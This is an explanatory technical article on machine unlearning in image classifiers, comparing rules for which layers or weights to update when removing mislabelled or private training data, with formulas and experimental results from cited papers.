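# Which layers to update when removing bad training data from a trained network

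## Removing bad training data by changing part of a network

Machine unlearning removes the influence of some training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Its first purpose was to comply with privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in European data-protection rules. Developers can use the same techniques when they discover after training that some of the data were wrong. Many unlearning methods change only part of a neural network, so they need a procedure, called a selection rule, for deciding which layers or weights may change.

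A developer might train an image classifier on 50,000 pictures and then learn that 2,500 of them have wrong labels, such as a cat labelled "dog". Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025) tested this case with the same numbers in *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, using handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). They evaluated the repaired networks on 10,000 images not used in training.

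The 2,500 mislabelled pictures are the forget set, the data whose influence must be removed. The remaining 47,500 are the retain set, on which the network should keep performing well. The most direct repair is to discard the network and train a new one, called the retrained reference, without the forget set. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, treat this network as the baseline for every method that needs less computation. Because training involves chance, two retrained networks never have identical weights. Exact unlearning therefore requires the distribution of possible networks after unlearning to match the distribution after retraining, while approximate unlearning requires only that the two be close.

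Retraining is often impractical. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) notes that it is expensive, that privacy rules may forbid keeping the original data for retraining, and that some systems learn from a stream of data that is not stored.

The developer can either delete the bad examples or correct them. Malekmohammadi and colleagues cover both cases with one loss, where $\ell$ is the error on a single example, $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $D_r$ is the retain set and $\tilde D_f$ is the corrected version of the forget set:

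$$L(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in \tilde D_f}\ell(\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)$$

Deletion leaves the second sum empty, so the network keeps only what it learned from the other 47,500 pictures. Correction fills that sum with the 2,500 pictures under their right labels, so the corrected network should be compared with one retrained on all 50,000. Warnecke and colleagues argue that deleting whole examples needlessly reduces accuracy when only a label or a feature is wrong. But correction requires knowing the right labels. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) handles flipped labels by removal, so it doesn't need the right ones.

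### Weights, gradients and curvature

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's weights are the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, so a weight of 0.5 on an input of 4 adds 2 to the output. A simple layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights. In a classifier, the last layer turns a list of features into one score per class. Malekmohammadi and colleagues use a standard network, ResNet-18, for CIFAR-10. It has 11,181,642 adjustable numbers. Its last layer turns 512 features into ten class scores and has 5,130 of those numbers, about 0.05%.

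Training lowers the loss by adjusting each weight according to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If raising a weight from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.03, its gradient is about 3, and a training step will lower the weight.

Near the end of training the gradient over the whole training set is close to zero, and curvature takes over. The Hessian diagonal holds, for each weight, the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight alone. Moving one weight by a distance $d$ raises the loss by roughly half its Hessian diagonal entry times $d^2$. With an entry of 20, a move of 0.1 costs 0.1; with an entry of 0.2, the same move costs 0.001. The loss is sharp along the one weight and flat along the other. (The full Hessian also has an entry for every pair of weights, which the diagonal ignores.)

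Second derivatives are awkward to compute, so many methods use the Fisher diagonal instead. For each weight, this is the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a label. If four examples have gradients of 3, −3, 1 and −1 at one weight, the gradients average to zero, as they should in a trained network, but their squares average to 5. A large value means that individual examples have strong effects on the weight, even though those effects cancel out.

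### The masked update

An unlearning method that changes only part of a network takes steps of the form

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta_k\,(m\odot u_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ contains all the weights after $k$ steps, $u_k$ is the direction the method proposes, and $\eta_k$ is the step size. The mask $m$ has a one for each weight that may move and a zero for each frozen weight, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. For example, if the weights are 0.5, −1.2 and 0.8, the proposed direction is (2, −1, 4), the step size is 0.1 and the mask is (1, 0, 1), the updated weights are 0.3, −1.2 and 0.4.

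Four decisions go into this formula, and authors often bundle them under a single method name.

One is the score that ranks the weights. In SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) use saliency, the size of the forget-set gradient at each weight, and open every weight whose saliency reaches a threshold $\gamma$:

$$m=\mathbf{1}\big(|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;D_f)|\ge\gamma\big)$$

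They then train the unfrozen weights on the forget set with random labels. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains that confining this disruptive training to some of the weights helps preserve accuracy.

Another is granularity, the size of the unit that a rule selects: a single weight, a channel (the group of weights that computes one feature map), a layer or a block of layers. When *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) scored channels, it selected 229 of 256 in one layer of the third stage and 31 of 64 in the network's first layer. In the fourth stage, it selected none of the channels in one layer and 72.5% of those in a neighbouring layer. A rule that selects whole layers could not make these partial selections.

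The share of weights allowed to change also needs a separate control, because a mask can succeed through its size alone. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) replaced the SalUn mask with a random mask of the same size. On CIFAR-10, the two masks gave similar results at four mask settings between 0.1 and 0.7, with small differences in both directions and a maximum gap of 5.7 percentage points for any class. Results varied more on the harder CIFAR-100, but the saliency mask had no consistent advantage at any setting. A good result for SalUn is therefore not by itself evidence that its saliency mask selected the right weights.

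The last decision is how to update the selected weights. Gradient steps can raise the loss on the forget set, fit random labels to it, or continue training on the retain set. An influence update makes one calculated change that estimates the effect of retraining on corrected data. Dampening shrinks the selected weights towards zero, so a factor of 0.25 changes a weight of 0.8 to 0.2. A reset discards the trained values of the selected weights, which are then relearned from the retain set through fine-tuning (a short further round of training). *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) separates the rule that makes the mask from the update, so one mask can be paired with several unlearning algorithms.

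A fair test of a selection rule varies only the mask. In experiments on language models, this means giving every candidate the same objective, optimizer, sequence of training batches and cap on the number of open weights, as Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. Many comparisons don't meet this standard. Malekmohammadi and colleagues, for instance, compare their one-step change to a chosen layer with several rounds of fine-tuning on all the weights, which mixes the choice of weights with the choice of update. Their comparison with the last layer is cleaner because it uses the same one-step change.

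### Reasons for changing only a part, and the risk

The simplest reason to update only part of a network is to reduce computation, though the saving depends heavily on the update. Some methods need the inverse of the full Hessian, whose size grows with the square of the number of weights. It has about 125 trillion entries for the whole ResNet-18 and about 26 million for its last layer. With ordinary gradient steps, the saving is much smaller. Gradients must still be computed back to the earliest layer that contains a weight being updated, so a mask scattered over all layers saves little time. Freezing everything below the last layer saves more, and *Layer Attack Unlearning* (2023) reports that changing only the classification layer was faster and more accurate than changing the whole network.

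The curvature formula gives only weak support for the idea that freezing weights reduces damage to retained accuracy, even though a frozen weight adds nothing to the loss on the retain set. Suppose that forgetting requires a total shift of 1, which can be split in any way among ten weights with equal curvature $h$. Moving one weight by 1 raises the retain loss by $h/2$, while moving all ten by 0.1 raises it by a tenth of that. Restricting the update helps only if the weights being updated matter more to the forget set than to the retain set, which a good score has to establish.

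A third reason to change only part of a network is to get a mathematical guarantee. Warnecke and colleagues prove certified unlearning for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. In its strict form, certification means that the probability of ending up in any given set of models differs from its value under retraining by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 1.11 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. They could not offer this guarantee for deep networks, whose losses are not convex. But if every layer except the last is frozen, training only fits a linear classifier on fixed features, and this problem is strongly convex once training includes a penalty on large weights. The guarantee then covers the last layer but not the features, which still come from training on the forget set. According to *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), later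 work extends certification to some non-convex losses.

That gap in the guarantee is also the main risk of any partial update, because the frozen layers keep whatever they learned from the forget set. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed one whole class from CIFAR-10 classifiers by training on random labels. Updating only the last layer cut accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, the same as updating the full network, and gave slightly higher accuracy on held-out data from the retained classes (93.39% against 92.93%). By these output measures, the last-layer update did better with less compute, even though it left every feature in the network unchanged.

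### Measures of success, and how they disagree

Retained accuracy is the network's accuracy, after unlearning, on data it was not supposed to forget. Fan and colleagues compute their "remaining accuracy" on the retain set, which is training data, and report test accuracy separately, while Gao and colleagues use held-out images. Forget accuracy is accuracy on the forget set or, when a whole class must be forgotten, on held-out images of that class.

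Membership inference is an attack that predicts, usually from a network's outputs, whether a given example was in the training data. If unlearning worked, the attack should do no better on the forget set against the unlearned network than against the retrained reference. A weak attack can make any method look good because it does poorly even when unlearning has failed.

Two other tests check what the network retains of the forgotten data. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features. Gao and colleagues freeze the features and train the probe on the full dataset, including the forget set, so it measures how easily a new last layer could recover the forgotten class. Relearning tests involve training the unlearned network a little further on forgotten data and counting the rounds until its performance returns.

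For one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, averaged over choices of the class, Gao and colleagues report:

| Network | Retained accuracy, held-out | Forget accuracy, held-out | Linear probe on the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 93.98% | 94.02% |
| Retrained reference | 94.74% | 0.00% | 77.35% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 94.26% | 47.67% | 89.71% |
| Random labels, all weights | 92.93% | 0.00% | 92.49% |
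| SalUn | 93.19% | 0.00% | 92.57% |

Fine-tuning on the retain set gives the best retained accuracy of the three unlearning methods, but the model still recognises almost half of the forgotten class. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) explains this failure to forget using linear regression with more weights than examples. In this setting, the trained model already fits the retain set perfectly, so further training on it has no error to reduce, and the loss on the forget set stays at zero. Random labels and SalUn pass both output tests, but a probe can still recover nearly all of the forgotten class.

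High probe accuracy alone does not prove that the influence of the forget set survives, because a probe recognises the class 77% of the time even from the features of a network trained without any pictures of it. Features that separate the other nine classes are also useful for the tenth. The suspicious part of SalUn's result is the 15 points above this 77%. When one class of CIFAR-100 is forgotten, the probe is instead more accurate on the retrained network (85.20%) than on the SalUn network (77.80%).

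Averages can also hide damage to predictions on the retained data. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compares unlearned networks with the retrained reference one example at a time and finds the harm concentrated on retained examples that resemble the deleted ones. In the running case, an update that ruined the predictions for 475 such examples would lower accuracy on the retained training data by only one percentage point.

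### Measuring the repair of wrong labels

Most of these measures come from privacy problems, where the forget set is accurate but someone wants it removed. When the labels are wrong, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as correct predictions, with no requirement to keep the bad examples secret, so membership inference is irrelevant.

When the pictures to be forgotten are mislabelled, forget accuracy is ambiguous because it should fall when measured against the wrong labels but rise when measured against the right ones. A network that answers at random on the 2,500 pictures will score low against the wrong labels, as intended, even though it hasn't been repaired. The probe's results also need a different interpretation, since it is good if a mislabelled cat still produces features typical of cats. Accuracy on the retained training data is a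 poor guide as well, because a large network can memorise its training labels and score close to 100% both before and after the repair.

Accuracy on clean held-out data avoids these problems because the labels are right, the network cannot have memorised the pictures, and accuracy reflects the harm that wrong labels do. In *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, the damaged classifier's accuracy fell from 86.07% to 45.36% as the share of flipped labels rose to half. Deleting correct private data usually lowers accuracy somewhat, whereas removing the influence of corrupted data should raise it, at least on the kind of input that the corruption affected.

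Overall accuracy can still be too coarse a measure to show a change in one class. If all 2,500 errors sit in one of ten equally common classes, a gain of ten points in that class raises overall held-out accuracy by only one point. Goel and colleagues therefore report accuracy on the affected kind of input separately from accuracy elsewhere, and Malekmohammadi and colleagues do the same when all their wrong labels fall in a single class. Comparing either figure with the retrained reference makes sense only if the developer has found all the bad labels, because the retrained network will also learn from any that remain in the retain set.

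## Updating only the last layer or the last few layers

The simplest selection rules choose layers by position. The mask is one for the last layer or last few layers and zero for all others, so a developer can specify it before looking at the forget set.

### The last layer as a linear classifier

With every layer except the last frozen, each picture $x$ becomes a fixed list of features $\varphi(x)$, which the developer can compute once and store. The last layer multiplies those features by its weights and adds one number per class, the bias. Training it is ordinary logistic regression. For two classes, with labels $y$ of +1 or −1 and the bias folded into the weights $w$, the loss is

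$$L(w)=\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot\varphi(x_i)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Along any unit vector $v$, example $i$ adds $p_i(1-p_i)(v\cdot\varphi(x_i))^2$ to the second derivative of the loss, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of its label. This term is never negative, and the penalty on large weights adds $\lambda$, so the loss curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. This does not hold for the weights of lower layers, because they affect the output through later nonlinear steps.

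A single lowest point makes removal easy to calculate. At the trained weights $w^*$ the gradient of the whole loss is zero, so the forget set's gradient $g_f$ and the gradient of everything else cancel exactly. Deleting the forget set leaves a gradient of $-g_f$, and one Newton step corrects for it:

$$w^-=w^*+H_r^{-1}g_f$$

Here $H_r$ is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data. For a single weight with a forget-set gradient of 2 and a remaining-data curvature of 50, the influence update raises the weight by 2/50 = 0.04. The update would be exact if the loss were quadratic. Logistic loss is only roughly quadratic, so the update leaves a small gradient that could reveal something about the deleted examples.

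In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) mask the leftover with noise. They add a random linear term $b\cdot w$ to the loss during the original training, so the gradient of the ordinary loss is never exactly zero. If the leftover has length at most $r$, and each entry of $b$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $cr/\varepsilon$, the $e^\varepsilon$ bound of certified unlearning holds, apart from an extra probability of $\delta=1.5e^{-c^2/2}$. With $r=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $c=5$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and $\delta$ is about six in a million. A rougher approximation needs more noise, which lowers accuracy.

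For a network with frozen features, "retraining" in this guarantee means refitting the last layer on the retain set with the same features, which does not give the retrained reference. In an extreme case, the frozen layers have memorised the forget set and compute a feature that equals 1 on those pictures and 0 on all others. A last layer fitted without those pictures gives this feature a weight of exactly zero, because the penalty pulls the weight towards zero and no retained example pulls it away. Refitting then meets the guarantee with $\varepsilon=0$, but anyone who inspects the features can still list the deleted pictures.

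The guarantee does cover the whole network when the features were learned from other data, such as public photographs. But in that case the developer may not need the approximation. Fitting the 5,130 numbers in the last layer of a ResNet-18 from stored features takes little compute, and a fresh fit on the retain set is exact. The Newton step is more useful when deletion requests arrive constantly or the stored dataset is very large.

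### Resetting or fine-tuning the last few layers

EU-k and CF-k update the last $k$ layers instead of only the last one. Goel, Prabhu and Kumaraguru (2022) proposed both in *Evaluating Inexact Unlearning Requires Revisiting Forgetting*, which predates their paper on corrective unlearning. EU-k (exact unlearning) replaces the weights of the last $k$ layers with random ones and retrains those layers on the retain set, keeping all earlier layers frozen. CF-k, named after catastrophic forgetting, trains the same layers on the same data but starts from the trained weights. When $k$ covers the whole network, EU-k becomes full retraining and CF-k becomes ordinary fine-tuning.

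For $k=1$, both methods reach the same solution if training runs long enough, because the penalised loss of a linear classifier has only one minimum, whether training starts from random weights or the old ones. CF-1 can still stop too early, for the same reason that ordinary fine-tuning often fails to forget. With two or more open layers, the loss is no longer convex, so the starting point can affect the result however long training runs. EU-k then has an advantage because it discards whatever the open layers learned from the forget set, though neither method changes what the frozen layers learned.

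*Layer Attack Unlearning* also updates only the last layer, but it computes the update differently. It aims to remove a whole class, so it needs new labels for the pictures in that class. Random labels would scatter similar pictures over unrelated classes and distort the boundaries between them, so the method uses a nearby class instead. To find one, it repeatedly nudges the features of a forgotten picture in the direction that raises the loss for the true class, until they cross into another class. If the features of a cat picture cross into the dog class, the last layer is trained to label the original picture as a dog. A second loss term trains the layer to reproduce the soft probabilities it gave to the nudged features, which helps keep the other boundaries in place.

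Ordinary adversarial attacks change the picture itself and need gradients through every layer. Slightly changing the features needs gradients through only one layer, which accounts for much of the speed. The procedure stops when the network misclassifies the forgotten pictures or after a fixed number of rounds. The stopping test checks only the network's outputs, and the features the network computes for a forgotten picture are the same at the end as at the start.

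### Tests of position

*Learn to Unlearn* gives the most direct measurement of what frozen early layers keep. One experiment's task was to remove 500 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures in a single class from a small convolutional network. EU-k retrained only the last three layers. The paper's own method, projected-gradient unlearning, changed weights in every layer, but only in directions that barely affect the network's outputs on the retain set.

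| Network | Error on the 500 deleted pictures | Error on held-out data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 9.28% | 9.78% | 1,021 s |
| EU-k, last three layers | 0.12% | 10.13% | 821 s |
| Projected-gradient unlearning, all layers | 9.92% | 9.86% | 88 s |

A network that never saw the 500 pictures gets about 46 of them wrong, roughly its normal error rate on new data. After EU-k, the number is below one. The three new layers had never trained on those pictures, so the advantage must have come from the frozen layers. The frozen layers had learned to group the 500 pictures with the rest of their class, so new layers trained on the other 4,500 pictures still classified almost all of the 500 correctly. EU-k also saved only a fifth of the retraining time.

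The same paper reports a better result for whole classes. When the forget set was five classes of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a ResNet-18's error on held-out pictures of the remaining classes was 53.15% after EU-k and 52.58% after full retraining. Error on the retained training data rose more, from 0.56% to 1.84%. Before testing, however, the researchers deleted the rows of the last layer that belonged to the five classes, so no network could predict those classes, whatever its features contained. The results therefore measure damage to the other classes and provide very little evidence that updating the last layers is enough to remove a class.

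In *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation*, Zuo, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested forgetting randomly chosen examples, with larger values of $k$. EU-5, EU-10, CF-5 and CF-10 all left accuracy on the forget set well above that of the other methods, and they take this as a reason to spread changes over the network. The 500-picture test found a difference in the same direction. But high accuracy on randomly chosen forgotten pictures is weak evidence alone, as Zuo and colleagues explain, because a good classifier recognises most new pictures of the same kind. In the 500-picture test, the retrained reference was right on more than 90% of pictures it had never seen, so only accuracy above that level counts as a trace of training.

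A comparison between early, late and spread-out positions comes from Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*. Their unlearning method has two phases. It first pushes the features of each forgotten picture at right angles to the features that the original network computed, by minimising

$$\sum_{x\in D_f}\sum_{l}\left[F_l(x;\theta)\cdot F_l(x;\theta_0)\right]^2$$

where $F_l$ is the output of block $l$, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\theta$ the current ones. It then fine-tunes on the retain set to repair the damage. The researchers tried three choices for the blocks in the sum: the first three, the last three, or the first, middle and last. On a vision transformer trained on 20 broad classes of CIFAR pictures, the spread-out choice gave the best balance between matching the retrained reference and resisting an attack. This held for deleting a class and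 for deleting individual pictures.

The choice of blocks here determines which outputs enter the loss, not which weights are updated. A loss on the last three blocks still sends gradients back through all the earlier ones, so the weights of every layer can change. The result supports checking for forgetting at several depths, but the experiment didn't test whether weights at several depths must be allowed to change.

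### Partial updates that vary with depth

Gogineni and Nadimi (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, update a share of the weights in every layer and vary that share with depth. When training on random labels, they recommend dense updates in the early layers and sparse ones in the late layers, arguing that late layers hold class-specific features which wrong labels would distort. When raising the loss on the forget set, they recommend the reverse, because that update could corrupt the general features in the early layers.

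Gogineni and Nadimi removed one class at a time from 12 combinations of dataset and network. In all 12, partial updates gave higher held-out accuracy on the retained classes than updating all the weights, with both random labels and loss-raising. On CIFAR-10 with VGG11, a plain convolutional network, retained accuracy rose from 57.07% to 66.31% with random labels and from 65.62% to 72.70% with loss-raising. With a small vision transformer, the gains were under one point. Accuracy on the forgotten class was near zero, except in some runs where it was a few points and the researchers had matched the partial and full updates.

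The paper doesn't test whether reversing the slope makes these results worse, so they aren't strong evidence for a depth rule. The success of opposite slopes could equally mean that each update has its own best depth or that changing fewer weights per step harms the retained classes less, whichever layers are involved. The mask also shifts along each layer after every round, changing which weights can be updated, so no weight need stay frozen for long. Gogineni and Nadimi argue that this differs from lowering the learning rate, but they don't compare it with a lower learning rate in each layer.

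Their third method, amnesiac unlearning, records the change that each training batch makes to the weights and later subtracts the changes from every batch that contained forgotten data. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, full subtraction left 13.64% retained accuracy. Subtracting only a random part of each record, with the smallest share in the early layers, left 73.72%, close to the retrained reference's 73.61%. The gap is large because almost every batch contained forgotten data. A tenth of the dataset belonged to the forgotten class, so the chance that a random batch of 128 pictures contained none of it was about one in 700,000. Full subtraction therefore undid almost all of the training, and nearly any smaller subtraction would have preserved more of it. Comparisons between partial subtractions are more informative. Choosing weights at random within each layer worked better than keeping the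 largest recorded changes or using a global ranking that ignored layers.

The advice on random labels is hard to reconcile with the default of updating the last layer. Following it would mean making the fewest changes in that layer, which is the only one *Layer Attack Unlearning* updates.

### Removing a class with one number

Success at forgetting a class, by the usual measures, requires far less than a layer. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, changed a single bias in the last layer. A classifier scores class $k$ as

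$$z_k(x)=w_k\cdot\varphi(x)+b_k$$

and predicts the class with the highest score. If a picture scores 12 for cat and 9 for dog, subtracting 15 from the cat bias turns the cat score into −3, and the prediction becomes dog. The same subtraction applies to every picture, so with a large enough shift the network never predicts cat again. Zheng and colleagues named the edit BiasShift and offered it as a diagnostic, to find out what the standard measures would accept.

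They accepted it. These are the results for ResNet-18 with one forgotten class of CIFAR-10, on held-out data:

| Network | Retained accuracy | Forget accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.53% | 93.20% | – |
| Retrained reference | 95.67% | 0.00% | 1,972 s |
| Fine-tuning all weights on the retain set | 93.93% | 0.00% | 204 s |
| Fine-tuning the last layer on the retain set | 95.98% | 0.00% | 69 s |
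| SalUn | 95.54% | 0.00% | 47 s |
| BiasShift, one bias lowered by 15 | 96.14% | 0.00% | 0.018 s |

BiasShift has better retained accuracy than the retrained reference and takes a hundred-thousandth of the time. Retained accuracy rises because the network used to mistake some pictures of other classes for the forgotten class and no longer can. Results were similar on larger problems. On CIFAR-100, forget accuracy fell from 76% to zero while retained accuracy moved from 76.49% to 76.56%. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on the forgotten class also fell to zero, without any loss elsewhere.

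Ordinary training uses the same route to some extent. The gradient of the loss with respect to a bias is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_k}=p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and the last term is 1 if $k$ is the right label and 0 otherwise. A class that is missing from the training data is never the right label, so its gradient is always positive and every plain gradient step lowers its bias. The speed depends on $p_k$. If the network gives the missing class a probability of 0.001 on retained pictures and the learning rate is 0.01, each step lowers the bias by 0.00001, and 10,000 steps lower it by 0.1. The length and strength of training therefore matter a good deal, which may be why fine-tuning brought forget accuracy to zero here and left it at 47.67% in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

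A low bias can reveal which class the developer removed to anyone who can read the last layer. Zheng and colleagues score how well the removal is hidden as $1/(1+\text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference between the average biases of the forgotten and retained classes. A gap of zero scores 100%, and a gap of 15 scores about 6%. But the retrained reference also has lower biases for the classes it never saw, so a gap is suspicious only if it is larger than retraining would produce.

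The paper's two remedies both change how the bias is trained. One adds a penalty when the bias of a forgotten class falls below a set limit. The other first trains briefly on the forget set with the gradient of that class's bias reversed, then repairs the network on the retain set. Both bring forget accuracy on this class to zero, and they keep retained accuracy at 95.89% and 96.70% respectively. Both also make the forgotten class harder to spot in the biases, but they freeze every layer below the last, so the features used to recognise the class don't change.

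### What the frozen features still hold

Gao and colleagues explain why a last layer can drop a class so cleanly. Late in training, when the error on the training data approaches zero, the features of a well-trained classifier tend towards a regular arrangement known as neural collapse. All pictures of a class have nearly the same features, the class averages are as far apart as possible, and the last layer's weights for each class point towards that class's average. Measured from their common centre and scaled to length 1, the averages $m_k$ of $K$ classes satisfy

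$$m_j\cdot m_k=-\frac{1}{K-1}\quad (j\neq k)$$

In an idealised network with ten classes, a picture scores 1 for its own class and −0.11 for each of the others. Suppose the sign of the last layer's weights for one class is reversed. A picture of that class then scores −1 for it and −0.11 for the other nine, so the network never assigns the picture to its own class. A picture of any retained class scores 0.11 for the reversed class, up from −0.11, but still scores 1 for its own. Forget accuracy is therefore zero and no retained prediction changes, so in this case an update can score perfectly on both measures without changing the features.

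Real unlearning methods leave the network in a similar state. Gao and colleagues found that the last layer's weights stay aligned with the class averages for retained classes but become misaligned for forgotten ones. A linear probe replaces those weights with newly trained ones, so it can recover the forgotten class.

For an update confined to the last layer, the outcome of a probe is known in advance. The features are those of the original network, so the probe gives the original network's result. The measurements by Gao and colleagues can therefore be read as a test of every last-layer method at once:

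| Forgotten classes | Probe on original features | Probe on retrained features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.02% | 77.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 | 94.00% | 67.33% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 75.00% | 85.20% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | 75.90% | 60.94% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 of 200 | 60.80% | 46.40% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.08% | 30.36% |

All the figures are held-out accuracy on the forgotten classes. In five of the six settings, all except the one that forgets a single CIFAR-100 class, the original features contain more information about those classes than the retrained reference does. In each dataset, the excess grows with the number of forgotten classes.

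That exception partly reflects the choice of probe. A second test in the same study assigns each picture to the class whose average features are closest, without fitting a new classifier. On this test, the retrained reference recognises the missing CIFAR-100 class 70.40% of the time and the original network 75.00%, which reverses their order on the linear probe. SalUn reaches 85.60%, although it scored below the reference on the linear probe. A claim that a method has or hasn't cleaned the features should hold under both tests.

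Updating all the layers can change the features, but doesn't always do so. Training the whole network on random labels barely lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-10. NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while training on the retain set, lowered it to 67.09%. SCRUB, which trains a network to diverge from the original network's outputs on the forget set and match them elsewhere, lowered it to 74.79%. Both are slightly below the reference, but both methods also lost retained accuracy, reaching 92.85% and 91.37% respectively, against 94.74% for retraining. In these results, the training objective seems to matter at least as much as which layers are updated.

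Gao and colleagues propose preventing the shortcut by setting the last layer's weights for each class to the average features of that class. The layer then can't become misaligned with the features, so forgetting has to happen in earlier layers. Combined with existing methods, this substantially lowers probe accuracy on forgotten classes and keeps accuracy on retained data high.

The leftover features can also let an attacker detect which classes were unlearned. The attack by Xiao and colleagues trains the network on a candidate class and tests how quickly it learns, since a network relearns a class it once knew faster than it learns a new one. On the 20-class task, the attack distinguished unlearned classes from unseen ones with 95.52% accuracy after random-label unlearning, when guessing would give 50%. An attack that used only the outputs of the same networks scored exactly 50%. Xiao and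 colleagues suggest that random-label methods are so vulnerable because they mainly change weights near the output. This is plausible, but the attack also reached 86.99% after fine-tuning all weights on the retain set. Their own two-phase unlearning method kept the attack's accuracy to 52.28% and took about 4% of the time that retraining takes.

### When the last layer is enough

Whether this counts against a last-layer update depends on the developer's goal. If someone has a right to have their pictures erased, an update that leaves the features behind has failed. Keeping the weights private reduces the exposure, but Xiao and colleagues also ran their attack without them. They built a copy of the network from its answers to 20 million queries and attacked the copy. After random-label unlearning, this attack was right 82.50% of the time.

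When the aim is to repair wrong labels, a developer can train a linear probe on the frozen features with the right labels and use it as the new last layer. If the probe does well on clean held-out data, the repair has worked, even though the lower layers were trained on the wrong labels. The developer can run this check in minutes, before considering anything that takes more compute.

The check will fail if the wrong labels shaped the features. If a large share of the cats were labelled "dog", the lower layers may have learned to discard the differences between the two animals, and no linear classifier using those features can then separate them. A milder problem appeared in the 500-picture test, where frozen layers kept placing training pictures according to their old labels. A cat memorised as a dog may likewise stay among the dogs after EU-k. This matters mainly if the system will process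 those same pictures again.

Lowering a class's bias is a poor repair for wrong labels because it reduces that class's score by the same amount for every picture. If cats mislabelled as dogs have made the network predict "dog" too often, lowering the dog bias will correct some of the cats but misclassify some real dogs. The method is better suited to blocking a whole class temporarily, since the change takes a fraction of a second to make or reverse.

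*Learn to Unlearn* gives another reason to treat the last layer differently in label repair. Projected-gradient unlearning normally forbids changes in the directions that the retain set relies on. With flipped labels, this restriction hinders the repair, because a mislabelled cat image needs to move towards the features and weights that already serve correctly labelled cats. The researchers relaxed the restriction only in the last linear layer, and still updated the other layers under it.

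## What curvature says about which weights to change

Unlike rules based on position, rules based on curvature account for how strongly the loss depends on each weight. The usual argument for them starts from the influence update.

### The influence update

The Newton step for the last layer covered only deletion. Warnecke and colleagues derive a more general version that also handles corrected labels and can apply to any set of weights. Let $L$ be the training loss on the original data, $\theta^*$ the trained weights, $D_f$ the forget set and $\tilde D_f$ its corrected version. The forget loss is

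$$F(\theta)=\sum_{\tilde z\in\tilde D_f}\ell(\theta;\tilde z)-\sum_{z\in D_f}\ell(\theta;z)$$

Adding $F$ to $L$ takes out the errors on the bad examples and puts in the errors on the corrected ones, so $L+F$ is the loss that retraining would minimise. The derivation makes this swap gradually, by minimising $L+\varepsilon F$ while $\varepsilon$ grows from 0 to 1. At each minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$ the gradient is zero:

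$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla F(\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

Close to the trained weights, $\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon)$ is about $\nabla L(\theta^*)+H(\theta_\varepsilon-\theta^*)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$ at $\theta^*$. The first of these terms is zero because training has finished. For small $\varepsilon$, $\nabla F(\theta_\varepsilon)$ is about $g=\nabla F(\theta^*)$, the forget-loss gradient at the trained weights. That leaves $H(\theta_\varepsilon-\theta^*)+\varepsilon g\approx 0$, and setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 gives the new weights $\theta^u$:

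$$\theta^u=\theta^*-H^{-1}g$$

The approximation is meant for small numbers, but the last step applies it to 1. This step ignores the change in curvature caused by swapping the data. In the earlier deletion example, a gradient of 2 and a remaining-data curvature of 50 moved a weight by 0.04. If the deleted examples had contributed another 5 to the curvature of the original loss, this formula would divide by 55 and move the weight by 0.036. Warnecke and colleagues' pseudocode computes the curvature on corrected data, which reduces the difference.

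The approximation gets worse as the forget set grows. For convex losses, one paper's bound on the leftover gradient rises with the square of the number of changed examples. Splitting one update into ten successive updates, each on a tenth of the examples, therefore reduces the total bound to a tenth. In the paper's tests on logistic regression, this greatly reduced the leftover gradient but took ten times as long.

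The first-order version does without the Hessian:

$$\theta^u=\theta^*-\tau g$$

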